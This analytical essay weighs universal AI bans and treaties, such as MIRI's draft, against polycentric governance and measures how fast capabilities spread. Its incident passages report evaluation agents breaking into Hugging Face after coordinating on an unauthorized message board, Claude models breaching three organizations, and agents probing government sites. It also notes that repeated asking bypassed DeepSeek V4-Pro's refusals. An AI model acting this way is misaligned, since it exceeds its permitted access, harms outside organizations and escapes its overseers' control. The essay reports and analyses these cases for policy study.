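Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require closing two gaps in government. States would need policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. They would also need a way to enforce cooperation among themselves, even when a government has strong reasons to refuse.

If a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack a system for preventing it. He applies this even to a well-governed state that refuses to set one up because its constitution protects privacy. To show how far prevention might have to go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person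 per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

A treaty that every state had signed could still fail to provide universal coverage, because a signatory might be unable to control people on its own territory. Perfect policing at home, in turn, would not stop two governments from racing each other. For AI, which gap matters more depends on the hardware that a dangerous system needs. Agreement among a few governments may be enough if the system needs a large data centre, but policing is much harder if it runs on equipment that any business can buy.

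Bostrom also doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiations take years, and by the time one holdout is ready to join, another country may have changed its mind.

Bostrom thinks universal coverage is the only general solution. He says this gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that he has not weighed it against the dangers of concentrating so much power. In practice he recommends starting with partial measures, such as tighter oversight of biotechnology, while warning that they protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a time.

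### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI explain the reasoning in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say that an AI system's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand, and developers already fail to stop current models from deceiving users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals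 could permanently disempower humanity, so there would be no second attempt.

In the ten-jurisdiction example, Yudkowsky and Soares would consider companies in the nine strict jurisdictions just as dangerous as the company in the tenth, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. Licensing would not help, since the regulators do not know either. Universal coverage therefore has to mean a universal ban, at least until the science improves.

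Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. But the size of the risk does not determine which rules would reduce it. Strict universal standards might be better than a ban if careful developers can make superintelligence much safer than careless ones can. The case for a ban depends heavily on the claim that no developer is close to being able to make it that much safer.

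### What the draft agreement would ban

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contained a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The more detailed MIRI draft would prohibit any new training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times the draft's threshold for a ban. The draft would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could continue to use existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as driving or medicine.

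Governments would also have to locate the world's AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. At half their peak speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an unmonitored cluster of this size would take about four years to reach the prohibited level. But it would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so a developer could complete some runs that require approval without inspectors noticing.

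Better algorithms would erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection, which is a serious weakness in a plan that must not fail even once.

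### Whom it would bind, and what would happen to outsiders

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council that decides by consensus. Other countries would join later but would have no vote unless the council expanded. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, instead proposes a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, that would make most decisions by majority. Both drafts are meant to cover the whole world.

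Each party would have to stop prohibited work within its own borders. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If there was credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, parties could sabotage or attack its facilities as a last resort. A party could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work. The plan meets the definition of universal coverage only because the parties would treat the ban as legally binding even on states that refused to sign.

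Yudkowsky and Soares expect that enforcing a ban would rarely require force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, they argue that a government that understood the threat would have no reason to cheat, because building superintelligence would be suicide. They accept that some government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong.

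The kind of cooperation problem governments face depends on which odds they accept. If going ahead alone means certain death, they mainly need reassurance that others also understand the danger. If they believe in the 95 percent chance of success, under the ban each holds back in exchange for the others doing the same. The plan is easiest to enforce when every major government already shares the view behind it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough to stop.

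Their argument for including everyone rests on how quickly others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. These estimates support the claim that partial agreements eventually fail. By the same estimates, an agreement between the two countries would give researchers and governments considerably more time than a pause by one, which would be valuable if either could use it well.

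### How one lax actor undermines the rest

A lax jurisdiction weakens the others partly because restricted work can move there, in whole or in part. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Each government could treat the work as someone else's problem. To prevent this, the draft makes every government responsible for the part done on its territory. Large data centres are difficult to hide or move, so relocation is probably a greater danger for research and small training runs than for the largest runs.

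Competition can do damage even if nobody moves. The AI Safety Fundamentals team argues that a developer that cuts corners may collect all the profit from being first while bearing only a small part of the risk it creates for the world. A rival that fully understands the danger may then cut corners too, because it thinks its own system would be less dangerous than the first developer's. The first developer sees this and hurries more. Each can sincerely believe that slowing down alone would make the world less safe.

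The team adds that rivals catch up quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size. Within roughly another six months, about six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel. But size is a poor measure of quality, and the team notes that some researchers considered the Chinese models largely replications that performed much worse. The example is better evidence that rivals imitate quickly than that they match the original's performance.

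If a lax actor releases a model's weights, the release cannot be undone. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophic system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as its training. The MIRI draft assumes that governments will act before a dangerous model becomes public, and it offers no solution if they do not.

### Company pauses and the calls to pace development

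In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the racing argument predicts. A promise that depends on having a lead is weakest when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. But companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to abandon expensive promises, so this does not prove that competitors forced Anthropic to make the change.

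Later in the year, companies did pause some work without waiting for their rivals. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Competition evidently does not rule out all restraint. But these pauses followed failures that had embarrassed the companies, and a pause of a few weeks does not show that a company would give up its lead.

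On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, but the two harder proposals depend on other companies and governments. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

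Washington's answer was close to a refusal. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The White House accord is only voluntary. Beijing has been more sympathetic to cooperation, and Xi's call in November for closer coordination on safety leaves room for talks, but a government can coordinate on safety without agreeing to slow its own companies. Supporters of universal coverage see the episode as confirmation that even worried developers cannot solve the problem among themselves. It also makes their own remedy less likely, since both governments would have to impose it.

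### Could one actor really do it?

The premise that one actor could cause a global catastrophe has not been tested directly, but events in July 2026 bear on part of it. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation organization METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

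Other failures took time to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so the public may have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

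These failures happened at leading companies, which should be among the best equipped to avoid them. They weaken the claim that safety rules need to reach only a few reckless outsiders, and they show that a developer can lose track of its systems for days without intending any harm. Yet breaking into computer systems is far less serious than causing harm on a civilizational scale. A lax foreign jurisdiction was not to blame either, and better supervision inside two American companies might have prevented the breaches without any treaty.

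Evidence about biological weapons, the danger in the ten-jurisdiction example, points the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks representing stages in producing a virus, and the models' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean much.

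The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. So few participants succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. They did better at growing cells, for which the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, than at assembling DNA, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

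Results on computer-based tasks are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Knowing the right answer evidently does not make someone able to carry it out by hand. That gap offers some protection against an untrained person working alone, but we can infer much less from it about trained biologists or a well-funded group.

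The laboratory trial cannot show what current AI makes possible. It used models from mid-2025. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But even a much larger effect would not show that one small group could make a pathogen, release it and overwhelm every country's defences.

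Neither the trial nor the breaches tested the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The models in the trial only advised people, and OpenAI's agents were far from able to overpower humanity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a direct test of their claim would be the catastrophe, so governments must decide on indirect evidence. That is a reason to take weaker warning signs seriously, but it also means that Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence rests mainly on an argument about how future systems will behave.

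## The case for governing through many centres

Yudkowsky and Soares want one rule for the whole world because they think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. Supporters of decentralized management argue instead that if nobody knows which rules will work, it is risky to have one body write them. They want many authorities to try different rules and copy the ones that succeed. Political scientists call this arrangement polycentric because it has many centres of decision-making.

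### Police departments and fisheries

The idea comes from a dispute about American cities. Critics in the 1950s thought the many overlapping governments in a metropolitan area were chaotic. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that independent authorities could work as a coherent system if they took account of one another by competing, cooperating or using some central means of resolving their conflicts.

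Vincent's wife, Elinor Ostrom, spent decades testing the idea and won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Ostrom (2010) recalls the early results in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. Researchers in California found that public and private agencies had organized water supplies productively without a clear hierarchy. She and her colleagues then compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. They never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to citizens. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated one another's work. Areas were more efficient, however, where only a few agencies ran support services such as crime laboratories and radio communications, so the best scale depended on the task.

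Ostrom's best-known work concerns fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and other shared resources that users can exhaust. Many small and medium-sized groups cooperated to manage these resources, although conventional theory predicted that users would ruin them unless an outside authority imposed rules. According to Ostrom, this happens when people understand the problem, know who else is involved and can build trust over time. In the systems that lasted, users also monitored one another and punished first offences lightly and repeated offences more severely. People overused the resource, much as the theory predicted, when they were anonymous and could not communicate, as in some laboratory experiments.

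Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since the leading developers are few and know one another. But they guard their methods closely, and the US-China dialogue has not yet produced a public way for either government to check the other's conduct.

### Ostrom's extension to global problems

In 2010 many scholars assumed that only an enforceable global treaty could limit climate change. Ostrom agreed that the world needed a treaty, but argued in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that everyone else should not wait for it. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits, such as lower heating bills and cleaner air, so households and cities have reasons to act alone. More than a thousand American mayors had pledged reductions, ten north-eastern states had set up a carbon market and the European Union had a larger one. Ostrom thought such efforts would add up, and that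 governments would learn from each other's experiments. She also argued that a global policy by itself was unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms to work.

Ostrom was frank about the weaknesses of governing through many centres. Strict rules in Europe could push factories to countries with lax ones, a problem known as leakage. Some companies appeared to be manufacturing a potent greenhouse gas mainly to collect carbon credits for destroying it. One study of 93 projects found that most of the consultants hired to certify the reductions lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. Ostrom also acknowledged that existing efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions.

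### Cheating that a commons can survive

Climate change is largely a total-effort problem. If California avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, the atmosphere contains a tonne less than it otherwise would, even if another government does nothing. Refraining from building a dangerous AI system is different, because if nine developers refrain, a reckless tenth can still build one.

Defenders of the weakest-link objection can reply that failure was survivable in most of Ostrom's cases. In a comparison by her colleague Shui Yan Tang, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. That is an impressive record for people the theory expected to fail, but seven systems did not perform well. When an irrigation system fails, some farmers lose crops and others can learn from the mistake. If even one AI developer caused an irreversible catastrophe, nobody could use the lesson. Light punishment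 for a first offence also makes sense only if everyone survives that offence.

The institutional setting differs too. American police departments and water agencies operated under state governments and courts, which could settle disputes and deal with those who refused to contribute. No comparable body has authority over the American and Chinese governments. Residents' ability to move to a better-run city also helps to discipline local governments, but nobody can escape a global catastrophe by moving.

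This is the most serious difficulty for the polycentric view, but Ostrom's work is still relevant because many failures on the way to a catastrophe are recoverable. Developers can learn from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and regulators can compare which tests missed the problem. Her findings apply well to that kind of learning, as long as the failures come in roughly increasing order of severity and the authorities act on the early ones.

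### Slowness, brittleness and the price of membership

If polycentric systems have these weaknesses, a central institution may seem the obvious alternative. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies to see how such an institution might fare.

A central institution would probably take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Large memberships slow negotiations further. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut, although those talks also covered many more subjects. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be a hard case, because a few states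 have much more at stake than the rest and companies know far more than most governments.

A central body can be brittle once it exists. Its stability makes it hard to change when the problem changes, and companies that want to influence it need to lobby only one institution. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later, better proposals, and if it survives but achieves little, it can block alternatives. A patchwork of institutions would fail as completely only if all of them failed at once.

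There is also a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement of 2015 few binding obligations, partly so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, so the other parties had accepted weaker rules for only temporary American membership. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI body will probably have to limit its membership to have strict rules, or weaken its rules to attract everyone. This is a difficulty for the weakest-link objection, which depends on a central body having both strict rules and wide membership.

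They also found advantages to centralization. Central bodies save poorer countries the cost of attending many separate meetings, and they can stop agreements from working against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of refrigerants that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and no higher environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has enforced common rules across most of world trade. Good design can also make a central body less brittle, for example by having its rules expire unless members renew them. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching how well the existing institutions coordinated before deciding whether to centralize, because they feared that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

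### A universal regime has a weakest link of its own

A treaty that depends on every major power can collapse if one withdraws. Suppose a regime fails if any indispensable member leaves, and each such member has an independent 2 percent chance of leaving in a given year. With two such members, the chance of failure within ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. With ten, it is 87 percent. The numbers are invented, but the formula is the same one by which many small risks of catastrophe add up to a large one.

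The indispensable members also have to join. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe binding coordination as close to impossible for now. They argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international agreement on nuclear safety, so they want governments to draft agreements in advance, including limits on unacceptable risks. This plan works only if the world survives the crisis, which makes it uncomfortable for anyone worried about an irreversible catastrophe.

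Defenders of universal coverage can reasonably reply that covering everyone does not require everyone's consent. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China need to join at the start, and they would then pressure the rest. Only those two members would be indispensable, but the regime would depend on their willingness to coerce others, possibly including nuclear powers.

Governments can leave a patchwork too, by repealing their own laws, but its advantage is that the other laws stay in force. The remaining rules still provide most of their protection if a minor participant leaves, but they may provide very little if the United States leaves and keeps its frontier developers.

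### One regulator's mistake, or ten

When a single authority governs everyone, its mistakes affect everyone. Suppose each regulator has a 10 percent chance of failing to recognize a dangerous system, and regulators err independently. With one world regulator, the chance that the system goes unrecognized is 10 percent. With ten regulators, the chance that all of them miss the danger is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one misses it is 65 percent.

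Ten regulators are therefore much safer than one if a company needs approval from all of them, but much more dangerous if approval from any one is enough, because of the unilateralist's curse. Today's arrangements are closer to the second case. The EU can keep a model out of its market, but a developer in a lax jurisdiction does not need the EU's permission to train it.

The comparison is reversed when the mistake is excessive caution. If a single regulator wrongly bans a valuable medical system, no one can use it. If there are ten regulators and only one approves it, the others can see the benefits and reconsider. The case for many regulators is therefore strongest for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes are local and reversible. The ten-billion-to-one figure is far too optimistic for real regulators, because they will tend to miss the same dangers if they all rely on the same tests or on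 what the developer tells them.

Dependence on a few controlled systems can create a similar vulnerability. This is a central worry in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. If thousands of applications run on a handful of models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses it, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it scarce may have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Among other policies, they recommend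 having several regulators, ideally in competition.

Their argument depends heavily on their view of AI. They expect it to spread slowly, like electricity, and to stay under human control. They regard as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues harmful goals nobody intended, because further research could show the true risk is zero. They think dangerous behaviour would come to light early, because a system would have to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

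The July break-in at Hugging Face is mixed evidence on this point. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had given them important work, and OpenAI later paused some training. But the test harmed an outside company, so it did not contain the danger it was supposed to reveal safely.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competing regulators and open-weight models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being prepared to change course. That advice is sensible for regulators, which a government can later merge, but much less convincing for open-weight models, which no one can recall once they are released. The weakest-link objection seems right about open-weight models, even if the risk is as speculative as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

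### The danger of a powerful enforcer

Universal rules need an enforcer, who could also become a threat. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that export controls on chips would not be enough to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because rivals catch up and companies sell access to their models. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to other capable models, and would need continuing authority over what companies may release. As systems became cheaper to build, the restrictions would have to become more intrusive. New technologies would then prompt similar demands, and an emergency measure would become a permanent expansion of government power.

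Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the American government's earlier campaign against encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications, so they imposed export controls, proposed mandatory government access and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The example shows that governments can exaggerate a technology's danger and overlook its benefits, but it also shows a national political system correcting its own mistake.

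A world authority might be harder to correct. When one government becomes oppressive, people can flee, other governments can put pressure on it, and its citizens can see that life is different elsewhere. Nobody would be outside the reach of an oppressive global enforcer. If it also controlled the most capable AI systems, its subjects might never be able to remove it. A permanent global tyranny would be irreversible harm on a civilizational scale, so it would be a catastrophe in the same sense as the disasters the enforcer was meant to prevent.

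A fair comparison has to count both the danger of a reckless developer and the danger of a tyrannical world government, even though nobody knows the real figures for either. In the earlier example of fifty equally risky actors, extending the rules from forty of them to all fifty cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 13.1 to 4.9 percent. If creating the enforcer added more than about eight percentage points of annual risk of an equally bad tyranny, the extension would make the world less safe. In the example with one very dangerous holdout, full coverage cut the risk from 30.6 to 3.9 percent, so it would be worth a much larger risk of tyranny.

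The objector's best answer is that universal coverage does not require a world government, since national agencies could enforce the same rules and outside inspectors could check the results. The argument from abuse of power is therefore stronger against centralization than against universal coverage. The amount of surveillance also depends on what the enforcers need to find. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would intrude on very few people, unlike Bostrom's imagined system of wearable cameras for everyone.

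This answer is persuasive while dangerous systems need large and conspicuous facilities. It weakens as the necessary hardware shrinks, which is why the MIRI draft already restricts research. A supporter of the draft may reply that a catastrophe would bring harsher measures anyway, adopted hurriedly by frightened governments. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly observe that past crises often produced some kind of governance but did not reliably produce good governance. This supports designing the powers and their limits in advance, but it is not evidence that the limits would hold.

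### The cost of waiting

A universal regime may be worth having but arrive too late. Ostrom wrote that doing nothing until there is a global treaty "maximizes the risk involved for everyone".

Suppose a treaty takes eleven years, as Kyoto did from the start of negotiations to entry into force, and five developers each have a 1 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments wait, the chance of a catastrophe before the treaty takes effect is about 42 percent. If four of the five immediately accept rules that cut their risk by 90 percent, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Even a strong supporter of universal coverage should want that reduction. But if the fifth developer has a 30 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, one is almost certain within the eleven years, whether or not the other four accept rules.

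Few people who want universal coverage propose doing nothing in the meantime. Bostrom, for example, recommends starting with partial measures. The disagreement is about whether partial measures lead to universal ones. Cihon and colleagues give an encouraging example in the many separate trade agreements that eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, but the process took decades, during which governments often failed to act or moved disputes to whichever body suited them. Partial measures can delay a broader agreement if they persuade voters that the problem is under control, or hasten one by giving inspectors experience and showing reluctant governments that the rules are manageable. There are too few historical examples to tell which effect would be stronger for AI.

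### Many centres still need to coordinate

People in Ostrom's successful systems took one another into account, but AI companies have made little provision for acting together in an emergency. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of capability that trigger stronger precautions, but these triggers govern only the company's own decisions and treat each type of hazard separately. They do not establish who should act if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's computers but cannot improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Companies, infrastructure operators and governments might have to discuss such a case for the first time while it was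 happening.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not assess how companies would perform, but events in July are consistent with it. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. An agreed way to trace attacks by AI agents might have shortened that delay.

Mengesha explains the gap as a collective-action problem. A company that prepares for emergencies bears the cost, while the benefits go to everyone. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In climate-cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players who did not know the threshold for disaster stopped investing in a common defence, even though they understood the stakes. AI developers do not know the danger threshold either, so goodwill may not be enough to make them cooperate.

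The proposed remedy is a public register of responses to possible emergencies. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to each. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond that they would lose if they broke their commitments. A single country could start a register, or two countries could agree on one, and others could connect theirs later if the procedures were compatible. Similar arrangements already help separate authorities coordinate in other fields. The International Health Regulations, for instance, require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

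This is a practical form of polycentric governance, but Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that companies might persuade the panel to ignore inconvenient scenarios. Mengesha also accepts a large part of the weakest-link objection. Nuclear and public-health authorities learned to coordinate partly through accidents, but AI's potential harm is so severe, and the time to respond so short, that learning this way may be "undesirable or infeasible". Authorities would have to practise before the first disaster. Even then, the register could improve the response to a failure by a developer that refused to file a plan, but it would not make the failure less likely, because that developer would be no more careful than before.

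## How many actors can reach the frontier, and for how long

Only a few companies can currently build the most capable AI systems, and emergency plans would be easier to coordinate if only those few had to file them. One reply to the weakest-link objection is that rules for a handful of firms in two or three countries would therefore cover every developer that matters, so strict laws in the United States and China could address most of the risk.

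The reply could be right today and wrong in a few years, so its value depends on how long the number of capable actors stays small.

### The developers near the frontier

In late November 2026 Anthropic had the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. China's other leading laboratories include Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds Tencent and ByteDance. A generous count would also include two more American companies. One is xAI, whose Grok 4 was among the best models of mid-2025. The other is Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model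 on 1 December, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

That makes thirteen companies, six American and seven Chinese. Only four of the American companies are clearly ahead of every Chinese one. Neither Tom's Hardware nor 80,000 Hours names a frontier developer in a third country.

The cost of computing power keeps most others out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Doing that in 100 days would take about 116,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The chips would cost around $3.6 billion at 2025 prices, not counting buildings, electricity and staff. The training run itself costs less than this because the chips can be used again afterward, but a newcomer still has to buy or rent them.

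Matching a leading model costs much less than building it first. Less than seven months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which has about the same score on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eighty-sixth as many as Grok 4 took. About 1,300 H100s, costing about $42 million, could do that in 100 days. This comparison exaggerates the usual difference, because many people think xAI used extra computing power to make up for inefficient methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with roughly an eighth of the computation, although Epoch calls its estimates for both models speculative.

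The national figures are similar. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Money and chips seem to affect who reaches a capability first more than who reaches it second.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

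Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so the number of developers matters less than the diffusion lag, which is the time between when a system first reaches a capability and when that capability becomes widely available.

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, not just a reasonable chance of being as good. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of about three months for 2023 to October 2025.

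Raschka used a different index and got similar results. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's model was 175 days behind when it came out.

Skill at cyberattacks has spread a little more slowly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most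 of 2025. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*).

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on difficult cyberattack tasks, it performed far worse than the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Companies may also have a capability for some time before they release it, and these comparisons cannot detect that.

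An average lag can also conceal sudden advances. In April, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber capability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months. Tom's Hardware projects that the general gap could widen to nine months as American restrictions on chips and copying take effect. But even if the true lag is twice the measured one, it is only about a year.

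Publishing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. AISI notes that a developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but not once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users with the weights can often reverse that training. AISI did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when the model refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

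### Distillation and theft

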